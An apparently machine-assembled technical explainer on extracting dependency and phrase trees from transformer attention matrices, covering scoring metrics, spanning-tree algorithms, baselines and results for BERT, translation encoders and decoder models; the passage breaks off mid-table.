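# Extracting parse trees from transformer attention weights

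## Parse trees, attention matrices and how extracted trees are scored

A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammar that shows which words form phrases, or which word depends on which. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current translation systems and language models. Its core operation is attention. For every pair of words in a sentence, the network computes a weight that determines how much one word contributes to the new vector of the other. Transformers are ordinarily trained to translate sentences or predict missing words, without parse trees, so anything they learn about grammar is a by-product. But a table of weights between words resembles the information needed to build a parse tree, and since 2018 researchers have asked whether they can extract one from it.

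Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, framed the problem the way most later work on dependency trees has. They treated the words of a sentence as points and the attention weights as the strengths of the links between them, extracted a tree of strong links, and compared it with the tree linguists had drawn. The score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of tree was the target, how the weights were processed beforehand, and how well a method that uses no grammar would have scored.

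### The two kinds of tree

The sentence "The cat chased a mouse" is enough to illustrate both parse trees and attention matrices. A dependency tree links every word except one to its governor, the word on which it depends. Most papers call the governor the "head", but "governor" is also used (de Marneffe and Nivre, 2019) and avoids confusion with "attention head".

```
        chased
       /      \
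     cat      mouse
      |         |
     The        a
```

"Chased" is the root, the one word without a governor. The subject "cat" and the object "mouse" depend on it, and each article depends on its noun. This analysis follows Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme meant to work for all languages. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) sets out the scheme's theory. Content words govern function words, so nouns govern their articles and prepositions, and main verbs govern their auxiliaries. The older Stanford Dependencies instead make the preposition govern its noun. An attention pattern that links nouns to their prepositions can therefore count as right under one scheme and wrong under the other.

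A phrase tree, or constituency tree, groups adjacent words into nested phrases instead:

```
             sentence
            /        \
  noun phrase        verb phrase
    /     \          /         \
  The     cat     chased    noun phrase
                              /     \
                             a     mouse
```

The parse tree for "The cat chased a mouse" can be written in brackets as [[The cat] [chased [a mouse]]]. It has four phrases of more than one word: "The cat", "a mouse", "chased a mouse" and the whole sentence.

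A treebank is a collection of sentences with trees that linguists have made or checked. Work on English phrase trees usually uses the Penn Treebank, particularly its *Wall Street Journal* sentences. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2020) tested on it, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used the same newspaper text with Stanford Dependencies. The Universal Dependencies project provides dependency treebanks for many languages. Its November 2025 release had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to the project's *Download UD treebanks*.

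The most important treebank for attention studies is Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD), which is small. Its creators took 1,000 sentences from news and Wikipedia and had professionals translate them, so every language covered has the same sentences. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 18 of the PUD treebanks. They note that the multilingual model they studied had probably been trained on some of the Wikipedia sentences, though only on the text, not the trees.

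### What an attention matrix contains

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a transformer layer that computes its own set of weights. From the current vector of each word $i$ it computes three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Written entry by entry, the attention formula of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

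where $n$ is the number of words and $d_k$ the length of the query and key vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query of word $i$ matches the key of word $j$. The attention head then outputs, for word $i$, the sum of all the value vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by $\alpha_{ij}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ only keeps the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors.

The weights for one sentence fill a square table, the attention matrix. Here is an invented one for the example sentence:

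| | The | cat | chased | a | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **cat** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **chased** | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **a** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| **mouse** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Each row shows how one word distributes its attention over the words in the columns. Every row sums to 1, but the columns can have other sums, such as 1.35 for "chased" and 0.60 for "a". The table is also not symmetric, since the weight from "The" to "cat" is 0.60 and the weight from "cat" to "The" is only 0.20.

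Real attention matrices are rarely this tidy, but even this one does not directly give a tree. The largest weight in each row is on the correct governor for "The", "cat", "a" and "mouse". The root, "chased", should have no governor, but its row also sums to 1 and so has a largest entry, on "mouse". Since the largest entry for "mouse" is on "chased", the two words form a loop, which a tree cannot contain. A common solution is to use an algorithm that finds the maximum spanning tree, the tree that links all the words with the largest total weight. Researchers often also supply the gold root, which is the root word copied from the treebank.

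One sentence yields many attention matrices, one for each attention head. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the language model that most of this research uses. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads and so computes 144 matrices for every sentence. The larger version has 24 layers of 16 heads and computes 384. The translation models of Raganato and Tiedemann computed 48 in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence.

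BERT is also an encoder, so every word can attend to the words on both sides of it. GPT and its successors are decoders, which produce text from left to right and let each word attend only to itself and earlier words. The network enforces this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the exponential, which turns the upper right triangle of the matrix into zeros. This makes tree extraction harder. In the example, "The", "cat" and "a" all come before their governors, so their rows hold no weight on the correct word, and any trace of those three links has to be in the governor's row. A method that multiplies the weights of the two directions, as Ravishankar and colleagues do, would get zero for every pair of different words.

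### Merging word pieces and removing delimiters

Treebanks annotate whole words, but most models take word pieces as input. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces and splits rarer words into two or more of them. About 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data were split this way. To get a word-level attention matrix, they summed the columns of each split word's pieces and averaged the rows, and this has become the usual method.

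Suppose the tokenizer had split "mouse" into "mou" and "se". Attention to the two pieces is added, so if "cat" puts 0.10 on "mou" and 0.05 on "se", it puts 0.15 on "mouse". Attention from the pieces is averaged, so if "mou" puts 0.60 on "chased" and "se" puts 0.30, "mouse" puts 0.45 on "chased". After both steps every row still sums to 1. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, summed the rows instead of averaging them, so the row of a two-piece word sums to 2. The largest entry in that row is in the same position either way, but summing gives the word more influence when an algorithm compares weights from different rows, as a spanning-tree algorithm does. Raganato and Tiedemann avoided having to merge pieces by training their translation models on whole words, with a vocabulary of 100,000 per language, and accepted somewhat poorer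 translations.

BERT's input begins with a special marker, and a separator closes each stretch of text. Researchers also delete the rows and columns for these delimiters, because they aren't words and have no place in a parse tree. This can discard most of the attention weight. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator. An even spread would give about 1/64 to the two separators in a typical text of 128 pieces.

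Clark and colleagues suggest that an attention head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For instance, one attention head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and most words other than nouns attend to the separator there. They also measured how much changing the weight on the separator would change BERT's predictions, and found almost no effect from layer 5 onward. The explanation is plausible, but it creates a problem for tree extraction. If "The" puts 0.95 of its attention on the separator, its place in the tree depends on the remaining 0.05, which may be noise. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 would make that noise count as much as a confident link elsewhere, while leaving them unscaled would give "The" almost no weight. The choice makes no difference to the simpler task of finding the largest entry in a row, and Clark and colleagues report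 that even keeping the delimiters in would barely have changed the accuracy of most attention heads.

### Three scores

The next-word baseline is the easiest tree to practise on because it needs no model. Each word depends on the word to its right. In "The cat chased a mouse", "The" depends on "cat", "cat" on "chased", "chased" on "a", and "a" on "mouse". The last word, "mouse", has nothing to its right, so it is the root.

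The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words with the correct governor, where the root word counts as correct if the tree has the right root. The baseline is right about "The", "cat" and "a" and wrong about "chased" and "mouse", so its UAS is 3/5, or 60%. Supplying the gold root would raise that to at least 80%, because "chased" would automatically be correct. In a twenty-word sentence, the same help would add five points, which matters because the differences under discussion are often smaller than that.

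The undirected score (UUAS) ignores which end of a link is the governor:

$$\mathrm{UUAS} = \frac{\text{links that the extracted tree shares with the treebank tree}}{\text{links in the treebank tree}}$$

The treebank tree has four links: The–cat, cat–chased, chased–mouse and a–mouse. The baseline has three of them, so its UUAS is 75. UUAS is lenient because it ignores the direction of links. If the chain is reversed so that every word depends on the word to its left, the UAS drops to 0 because no governor is right, but the UUAS is still 75. Ravishankar and colleagues chose UUAS because some attention heads run from dependent to governor and others from governor to dependent. UUAS is still used for newer models, for example in *More Room for Language* (2024).

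Phrase trees are scored by bracketing F1. Precision $P$ is the share of extracted phrases that are also in the treebank tree, recall $R$ is the share of treebank phrases that are also in the extracted tree, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. For example, the right-branching baseline splits off one word at a time from the left, giving [The [cat [chased [a mouse]]]]. Three of its four phrases are in the treebank tree, but "cat chased a mouse" is not. The treebank tree also has four phrases, including "The cat", which the baseline misses. Precision and recall are therefore both 3/4, and F1 is 75%. If the scorer leaves out the whole sentence, which every tree gets right, two of the three remaining phrases match and F1 is 67%.

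A perfect score of 100 is often impossible because most extraction methods split every phrase in two, while treebanks leave some phrases flat. If the treebank has "a small grey mouse" as one phrase of four words, a binary tree has to add two phrases inside it, and both count as errors.

Scores also depend on how they are averaged. Kim and colleagues compute F1 for each sentence and average the results, so a five-word sentence counts as much as a forty-word one. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) pools all the links in a data set before computing the score, so longer sentences count for more. Trivial baselines do better on short sentences, so averaging by sentence gives them higher scores than pooling does.

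### What a tree without grammar scores

On the English PUD treebank, with the gold root, Raganato and Tiedemann measured a UAS of 35.08 for the next-word baseline. The reversed chain scored 10.39, trees from random weights averaged 10.1, and a parser trained on treebank trees scored 88.22. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) reports nearly the same figures for the two chains, 35.5 and 11.0. A rule based only on word position therefore finds the right governor for about a third of English words.

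The next word is often a good guess for a word's governor because English puts many small dependents directly before their governors: articles and adjectives before nouns, and auxiliaries before verbs. Clark and colleagues tried every fixed distance for each type of dependency in the Penn Treebank. "The next word" was the best guess for articles (right 51.7% of the time), adjectives (68.3%) and auxiliaries (71.5%). The rule works less well under Stanford Dependencies, where a preposition's noun usually has its governor to the left, and the next-word baseline scores only 26.3 overall in Clark and colleagues' results.

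Other languages need other baselines. Limisiewicz and colleagues computed both chains, each with the gold root, in nine languages and kept the better one, whose scores ranged from 29.7 in Indonesian to 49.3 in Korean. Ravishankar and colleagues' baseline links all neighbouring words without direction and scores 36 in English and 55 in Korean.

Kim and colleagues report an F1 of 39.4 for the right-branching baseline on Penn Treebank phrase trees. Random trees score 18.1, trees that split every phrase in the middle score 18.5, and left-branching trees score 8.7. Right-branching trees suit English because a word usually comes before the word it selects, as in "eat" before "food" and "to" before "Canada". The words after a verb therefore nest inside the verb phrase, to the right.

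Punctuation can undo this advantage. If the example ends with a full stop, which the Penn Treebank attaches directly to the sentence, every phrase in the right-branching tree extends to include it. "Chased a mouse" becomes "chased a mouse." and no longer matches. Only the whole sentence is still correct, and F1 falls from 75 to 22. Kim and colleagues removed punctuation and point out that this helps the baseline.

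The literature uses "right-branching" for both baselines. Clark and colleagues, Htut and colleagues, and Raganato and Tiedemann use it for the dependency chain in which each word depends on the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for the phrase tree. These are different structures, and they score well on English for nearly opposite reasons. The phrase tree scores well because verbs and prepositions come before what they select, and the dependency chain because articles, adjectives and auxiliaries come before the words that govern them. If each phrase in a right-branching phrase tree took its first word as governor, the tree would correspond to the reversed chain, which scores about 10.

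Another comparison, the random-weight control, runs the same extraction on an untrained transformer with random weights. The untrained network's score must come from its architecture, the extraction method or the search for the best attention head. That score includes the effect of any branching bias, a method's tendency to produce trees that lean one way. Kim and colleagues ran the control on XLNet, a language model similar in design to BERT, and got an F1 of 20.1 from its attention, two points above random trees. Htut and colleagues randomized all of BERT, whereas Clark and colleagues kept the trained word and position vectors and randomized the rest, which preserves much of the information about the words.

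Beating the random-weight control is not hard and does not show that attention encodes syntax. Clark and colleagues found five attention heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the next word. This pattern comes from training, so an untrained network will lack it. A head that always attended to the next word would produce the same links as the next-word baseline. In English, it would get about a third of the governors right without distinguishing a noun from a verb.

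## Dependency trees from single attention heads

To test whether any attention head does better than the next-word baseline, researchers need a rule for turning its attention matrix into links between words. The first studies used two rules, one that links each word to the one it attends to most and another that builds a maximum spanning tree. Both are training-free, meaning that neither uses a classifier trained on treebank trees to interpret the weights.

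### From an attention matrix to a tree

Clark and colleagues used the simpler rule, which takes the other word with the largest weight in each word's row as its governor. In some attention heads, governors may attend to their dependents instead, so they also tested each head in that direction. The rule treats every word separately, including the root, so it produces a list of links rather than a tree. This is enough to check whether a head connects objects to their verbs, but it is a weak test of whether the head contains the structure of a whole sentence, because the links don't have to form a single structure.

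The second rule chooses all the links at once. Given a root $r$, it assigns a governor $g(i)$ to every other word $i$ so that the total weight is as large as possible:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\max_{g} \sum_{i \neq r} \alpha_{i,\,g(i)} \quad \text{where the links } i \to g(i) \text{ contain no loop}$$

The result is the maximum spanning tree. Parsers trained on treebanks often end by finding this tree too. *Cross-lingual Transfer Learning for Javanese Dependency Parsing* (2024), for example, defines it in the same way for a parser whose matrix holds learned dependency scores. The attention studies use attention weights in place of the learned scores.

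The usual method for finding the tree is the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which Yoeng-Jin Chu and Tseng-Hong Liu published in 1965 and Jack Edmonds in 1967. Here is another invented matrix for "The cat chased a mouse". The gold root is "chased", so its row is not used yet.

| | The | cat | chased | a | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **cat** | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.15 |
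| **chased** (root) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **a** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.55** |
| **mouse** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | **0.40** | 0.10 |

The algorithm starts by taking the largest weight in each row, shown in bold. "The" depends on "cat" and "cat" on "chased", which is fine. But "a" depends on "mouse" and "mouse" on "a", so these two words form a loop with no connection to the root.

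The next step is to contract the loop, which means treating "a" and "mouse" as a single point. This point needs one link to a word outside. Whichever of the two words gets that link loses its link inside the loop, while the other word keeps its own. The algorithm therefore compares the total weight that each outside link would leave:

| Outside link | Its weight | Link kept inside the loop | Total |
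|---|---|---|---|
| mouse → chased | 0.25 | a → mouse, 0.55 | **0.80** |
| a → chased | 0.30 | mouse → a, 0.40 | 0.70 |
| mouse → cat | 0.15 | a → mouse, 0.55 | 0.70 |
| mouse → The | 0.10 | a → mouse, 0.55 | 0.65 |
| a → The, or a → cat | 0.05 | mouse → a, 0.40 | 0.45 |

The heaviest link out of the loop runs from "a" to "chased", but using it would mean removing the strong link from "a" to "mouse". Linking "mouse" to "chased" loses less weight. For links from an outside word into the loop, the algorithm keeps the larger of the two weights, so the link from "cat" to the contracted point has a weight of 0.15.

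The algorithm then takes the largest weights again on the smaller graph. "The" attaches to "cat", and both "cat" and the contracted point attach to "chased". This creates no new loop, but if it had, the algorithm would contract that too and repeat until none remained. Finally, it expands the contracted point, so that "mouse" depends on "chased" and "a" depends on "mouse". The tree has a total weight of 1.90, compared with 2.05 for the row maxima, and in this case it is the correct parse.

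Chu-Liu-Edmonds allows links to cross. In "The cat chased a mouse yesterday that was grey", the link between "yesterday" and "chased" crosses the one between "grey" and "mouse". According to *Learning Structured Text Representations* (2017), long-distance dependencies and free word order require such links. The Eisner algorithm (1996) finds the heaviest tree without crossing links. *Structured Attention Networks* (2017), which builds dependency trees into the attention mechanism, also rules out crossing links.

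Eisner's algorithm works upwards from single words. For every stretch of neighbouring words, it records the heaviest partial tree whose top word is at the left end and the heaviest whose top word is at the right end. It builds trees for longer stretches by joining trees from two adjacent ones. Each tree covers an unbroken stretch, so a link can't reach from one tree into the middle of another.

The two algorithms return the same tree for the matrix above. But if "The" put its 0.60 on the other article, "a", and only 0.05 on "cat", Chu-Liu-Edmonds would link the two articles, crossing the link between "chased" and "mouse". Eisner's algorithm, which forbids crossing links, would attach "The" to "chased" with a weight of 0.15. Neither tree is correct, but the second looks more like an English tree. This is a reason for caution, because forbidding crossing links adds grammatical knowledge that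 may not be in the attention weights. Raganato and Tiedemann used Chu-Liu-Edmonds, as did Htut and colleagues.

### Seven translation encoders

Raganato and Tiedemann trained seven models to translate from English, each into a different language. Each encoder had six layers of eight attention heads, which made 336 heads across the seven models. They ran Chu-Liu-Edmonds on each head separately, with the gold root, to parse the 1,000 sentences of the English PUD treebank. The table below gives each encoder's best head and the difference between its score and the next-word baseline of 35.08.

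| Target language | Training sentences (millions) | Best UAS | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 23.9 | 38.87 | +3.79 |
| Russian | 9.1 | 36.08 | +1.00 |
| Czech | 51.4 | 36.02 | +0.94 |
| German | 25.7 | 35.94 | +0.86 |
| Finnish | 3.0 | 35.30 | +0.22 |
| Estonian | 1.1 | 35.07 | −0.01 |
| Turkish | 0.2 | 31.81 | −3.27 |

Raganato and Tiedemann conclude that the models learn some syntactic relations because the best attention head in each layer scores far above the 10.1 of random weights. But the next-word baseline, which uses no syntax, beats random weights by just as much, and they acknowledge that the best trees score little more than this baseline.

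This may be because the highest-scoring attention heads reproduce the next-word chain with small variations, which would explain why their scores cluster so close to the baseline. Twenty of the 336 attention heads scored above 35, nineteen of them between 35.03 and 36.08, and none scored between 33.77 and 35.02. The trees also fit this explanation, since Raganato and Tiedemann found that the higher-scoring ones link each word to the next. Such trees get most compounds and fixed expressions right. Some lower-scoring attention heads produced trees with longer links, which seemed to them like attempts to capture more distant dependencies.

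The Turkish encoder had by far the least training data and the worst trees. Among the encoders with more data, translation quality did not correlate with tree quality. The Turkish encoder may have learned less grammar, or its attention to the next word may be less consistent, and UAS alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gap to the trained parser's 88.22 is much larger than any of these differences, and it has grown. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) reports a UAS of 95.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote each word's part of speech before naming its governor. That score is from a different English treebank, so it is only roughly comparable with 88.22. Unsupervised parsers may be a fairer comparison, since they also learn without trees. Raganato and Tiedemann cite scores of 27.9 to 51.4 for such parsers on another English data set, but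 those parsers had part-of-speech tags.

### BERT and RoBERTa

Clark and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads of BERT-base on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The best one had a UAS of 34.5, compared with 26.3 for the next-word baseline. They predicted each dependency from the most attended word, so they built no trees and needed no gold root. The margin of 8.2 points is larger than any in the translation encoders, but they call the best head "not much better" than the baseline and conclude that no single attention head does well at syntax overall. Accuracy can be much higher on individual relations. One attention head finds the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance baseline.

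Htut and colleagues applied both rules to larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer training on more text. Each has 384 attention heads. They used the English PUD treebank and ignored the direction of links. For each relation they report the best attention head, and they compare it with the most common distance between the two words and with a random-weight control. These are some of their percentages for the most attended word:

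| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa | Best fixed distance | Random-weight control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a verb | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Direct object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Article or other determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Preposition | 88.8 | 75.6 | 38.7 | 13.7 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

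The gains over the best fixed distance are large where the distance between the words varies, as it does between a verb and its object, and small for adjectives, which nearly always come just before their noun. An attention head that only followed positions would show no gains, so this pattern is encouraging.

The gains mostly disappear when one attention head has to supply the whole tree. With the spanning-tree rule, the best attention heads of BERT and RoBERTa have a higher UUAS than the next-word baseline in most layers, but Htut and colleagues don't consider the gap substantial. They conclude that some attention heads track particular relations but none parses the whole sentence. RoBERTa scores lowest on subjects, objects, adverbs and adjectives with the most-attended-word rule, and highest on the same four relations with the spanning-tree rule. Because the ranking of models reverses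 with the extraction rule, it can't measure how much syntax they encode.

They also tested whether fine-tuning would change the trees, using one BERT-large model fine-tuned on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and another on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Training on CoLA slightly lowered the scores for direct objects, from 86.4 to 84.2, and subjects, from 60.7 to 59.7, even though the task concerns grammar. Training on MNLI had a larger effect on relations between clauses. The score for adverbial clauses rose from 26.6 to 34.5 and the score for clauses as subjects from 48.1 to 63.0, while scores for short links fell slightly.

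The last of these gains may be based on very few clauses. All the percentages that Htut and colleagues give for clauses as subjects are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the 1,000 sentences contain only 27 such clauses. The rise from 48.1 to 63.0 would then be a rise from 13 to 17 correct links.

### Why one baseline has several scores

The next-word baseline scores 35.08 in Raganato and Tiedemann's paper and 26.3 in Clark and colleagues'. Ravishankar and colleagues, whose baseline links all neighbouring words, report 36 for English. All three baselines produce nearly the same chain of links.

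Part of the difference comes from the gold root, which Raganato and Tiedemann gave to the baseline as well as to the attention heads, and which Clark and colleagues did not use. Without the roughly five points it adds, the first score would be about 30, leaving a gap of about four points from differences in text and annotation.

Much of that gap probably comes from how the two schemes treat prepositions. In "a book of science", the baseline picks the correct governor for "of" under Universal Dependencies. Under Stanford Dependencies, the governors of "of" and "science" are both to the left, and the baseline gets both wrong.

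Ravishankar and colleagues' baseline has no gold root, but it ignores the direction of dependencies, so it also gets credit for words whose governor is directly to the left. This happens to make up for the missing root.

Margins over a baseline can't be ranked across papers. BERT's best attention head is 8.2 points above its baseline and the best translation encoder is 3.79 above a different baseline, but this doesn't show that BERT's attention is more syntactic, because the two experiments also used different treebanks, annotation schemes, extraction rules and treatments of the root.

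### What the gold root contributes

Raganato and Tiedemann use the gold root because attention weights contain no information about which word is the root. The root's row in the attention matrix sums to 1, as every other row does.

In a twenty-word sentence, a random tree with the gold root gets five points directly from that root. It also gets about one of the other nineteen governors right by chance, which adds another five. The total is almost exactly the 10.1 that Raganato and Tiedemann measured, so about half of their random score comes from the gold root. A similar share of the reversed chain's 10.39 must come from the root.

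The gold root also contributes indirectly, because the root determines the direction of the links. Without a gold root, one could try each word as the root and keep the heaviest tree. For the invented matrix, that is the tree rooted at "mouse", which has a weight of 2.05, compared with 1.90 for the correct tree. It contains the same four links, but the one between "chased" and "mouse" is reversed. The UAS drops from 100% to 60%, since both words now have the wrong head, while the UUAS stays at 100%. The procedure tends to choose as root a word whose own attention is spread thinly, since leaving out its row reduces the tree's weight the least, and there is no reason to expect that word to be the main verb.

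Neither Raganato and Tiedemann nor Htut and colleagues report scores without the gold root, so its indirect effect on real attention matrices is unknown. Raganato and Tiedemann's baselines also use the gold root, so their comparison is even in that respect. In a next-word chain with a fixed root, the last word has no right neighbour and must attach somewhere else. The last word is often a full stop, which Universal Dependencies attaches to the root. In a twenty-word sentence, an attention head that happened to link the full stop to the root would score up to five points higher than a chain that did not. Raganato and Tiedemann don't explain how their baseline attaches the last word, and their largest margin, 3.79 points, is smaller than this possible gain.

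Htut and colleagues gave the gold root to the extracted trees but not to the baseline. They expect this to improve their results slightly, and note that it affects all the models equally. The advantage strengthens their negative conclusion, because even with it the trees are hardly better than the baseline chain.

*More Room for Language* extracts trees without a root. It multiplies each weight by the weight in the opposite direction, then uses Otakar Borůvka's 1926 algorithm to find the maximum spanning tree of the resulting symmetric table. Because the tree has no root or directions, UUAS is the only suitable score, and the tree can't show whether the attention distinguishes a governor from its dependent.

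### The best of several hundred attention heads

Raganato and Tiedemann measured 336 scores for attention heads on the same sentences. The highest is 38.87, and more than half of the others are below 15. The baseline is a single rule, so choosing the best score after seeing the results gives the attention heads an advantage.

The first is luck. At about twenty words per sentence, the treebank has some 20,000 words. If each word were an independent trial, a score of 35 would have a standard error of about a third of a point, and the highest of 336 equally good attention heads would score about one point too high. Fifteen of the sixteen heads that beat the baseline do so by a point or less, so their margins could be due to luck. This estimate is crude, and probably too high for heads that follow the same chain and so get the same words right, but luck of this kind can't explain the score of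 38.87.

The second is the variety of patterns among several hundred attention heads. One of them may fit the treebank better than the next-word chain for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as how it treats final full stops. The highest-scoring head is in the encoder for Chinese, and no head in the other six encoders comes within 2.7 points of it. Translating into Chinese may require something special, or this training run may have been unusual, and one encoder per language is not enough to tell which. Even at face value, the 3.79-point advantage is less than one additional correct governor in a twenty-word sentence.

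Htut and colleagues' random-weight control shows how choosing the best attention head inflates scores when there are few examples. They also searched for the best of 384 heads in an untrained network. Its scores for common relations such as objects and articles are around 13%. Its highest score, 22.2%, is for clauses as subjects, which apparently have only 27 examples. The untrained network can't have learned anything about clauses, but only one of its 384 heads had to get six examples right to produce that score.

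A simple remedy is to choose the attention head on one set of sentences and score it on another. This would remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of having many different heads to choose from, so the baseline needs a comparable range of options. Clark and colleagues and Htut and colleagues partly provided this by choosing the baseline's best distance for each relation. Their gains for objects and determiners, often 30 points or more, are too large for selection to explain. The problem is serious only for whole trees, where the margins are small. Reporting the best head's score remained normal practice, and *More Room for Language* still used it as its main measure in 2024.

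### Decoder-only models

Nearly all current language models are decoders, in which a word can attend only to itself and earlier words. No one appears to have published a version of Raganato and Tiedemann's experiment for decoders, extracting a complete tree from each attention head without using treebank labels. Recent work has instead adapted the relation-by-relation method.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) studies small GPT-2 models trained for the paper and the Pythia models, whose developers released many intermediate versions. Its measure comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of BERT. For each word, the measure finds the strongest attention link to or from any other word. It then picks the best attention head for each relation and averages the results across relations.

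In a decoder, this comparison tends to favor links to earlier words, because later tokens spread their attention over more positions. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the tenth token divides its attention among ten positions, an average of 0.1 each. The tokens after it can attend to about 500 positions on average, and a token with 500 positions gives each an average of 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox rescaled the weights to correct for this and got similar results.

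Aoyama and Wilcox found that the score for how well attention matches dependencies rises abruptly during training, between 16 and 64 million tokens in their two-layer GPT-2 models and at around 512 million in Pythia. The models became better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences soon afterwards. When Aoyama and Wilcox penalised such attention during training, the score stayed near zero and the models did worse on the grammar test. Decoders therefore develop attention patterns that match dependencies, and these patterns seem to help them distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

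Both papers call their measure UAS, but it is not comparable with the UAS of a tree. It uses a different attention head for subjects, objects and articles, so choosing the head that identifies a word's governor requires the word's relation from the treebank, and a parser doesn't have that information.

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer decoders in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*. They ran GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on the English Web Treebank, with BERT-large for comparison. They linked each word to the word it attended to most and ignored the direction of the link. The best attention head for subjects was right 37% of the time in each of the three decoders and 67% of the time in BERT-large. The comparison favors BERT-large, because they counted a BERT link as correct if either word attended most to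 the other, whereas in a decoder only the later word can attend to the earlier one.

Their main finding is that the decoders' attention fits some pairs of words two links apart better than directly linked pairs. In "He sat on the chair", Universal Dependencies links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", but the attention fits the shortcut from "on" to "sat" better than the direct link between "sat" and "chair". In Llama 3, the best attention heads find 69.5% of such shortcuts and 31.1% of the direct links. This makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, since "chair" has not yet appeared when it processes "on". Sashida and colleagues take the shortcuts as evidence of a second route for syntactic information. A more mundane interpretation is that the shortcut is an ordinary link in another annotation scheme, Stanford Dependencies, where "on" depends directly on "sat".

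Proximity also explains some of the effect. Sashida and colleagues repeated the measurement without neighbouring words. For prepositions after verbs, the shortcut still scored higher than the direct link in all three decoders. For prepositions after nouns, as in "book of science", the shortcut's score in Llama 3 fell from 82.9% to 41.5%, below the direct link's 45.1%. The direct link also overtook the shortcut in GPT-2 XL, but not in Qwen3.

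To test whether the models use these attention heads, the researchers flattened the weights of the top-scoring 10% and measured accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell by 1.35 points when they chose the heads by the direct link and by 4.81 points when they chose them by the shortcut. An analysis limited to the links in one treebank would have missed the more important group.

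*An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extracts complete trees from the attention scores of several open-source large language models. The method trains no additional network, but it does require sentences with labelled trees. The code, which the GitHub user ChristLBUPT published as *IPBP*, uses these sentences to estimate how attention scores are distributed for each type of dependency, then infers a sentence's tree from those distributions. This puts the method between the training-free extraction of 2018 and 2019 and a trained classifier, and its results can't show whether any single attention head of a decoder contains a complete tree.

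## Dependency trees in eighteen languages and from groups of attention heads

English makes it hard to test whether attention follows grammar. Its word order is rigid and its words have few inflections, so a positional rule often picks the same governor as a grammatical one. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore extracted trees from single attention heads in 18 languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues covered nine languages and built each tree from several heads. Both studies beat their baselines by much more than the earlier studies had, though not in every language.

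### One attention head at a time

Ravishankar and colleagues used multilingual BERT, which has the same 12 layers of 12 attention heads as BERT-base and learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. They multiplied each weight by the weight in the opposite direction,

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ji}$$

and found the maximum spanning tree of the resulting table. They compare the product to the probability that a governor attends to its dependent and the dependent attends back. If "The" puts 0.60 of its attention on "cat" and "cat" puts 0.20 on "The", their link scores 0.12. If "cat" puts only 0.01 on "The", the score drops to 0.006, and a link between two words that give each other 0.10 would beat it. The method therefore favors mutual attention. This could hurt verbs, which have to divide their attention among a subject, an object and other dependents. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for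 Language Learning* (2026) instead follows Aoyama and Wilcox in taking the larger of the two weights, which also works for decoders.

The table gives the UUAS of the best attention head in each language. The baseline links each pair of neighbouring words, and the last column is from the fine-tuning experiment described below.

| Language | Baseline | Best attention head | Gain | After fine-tuning |
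|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | +13 | 78 |
| German | 36 | 49 | +13 | 76 |
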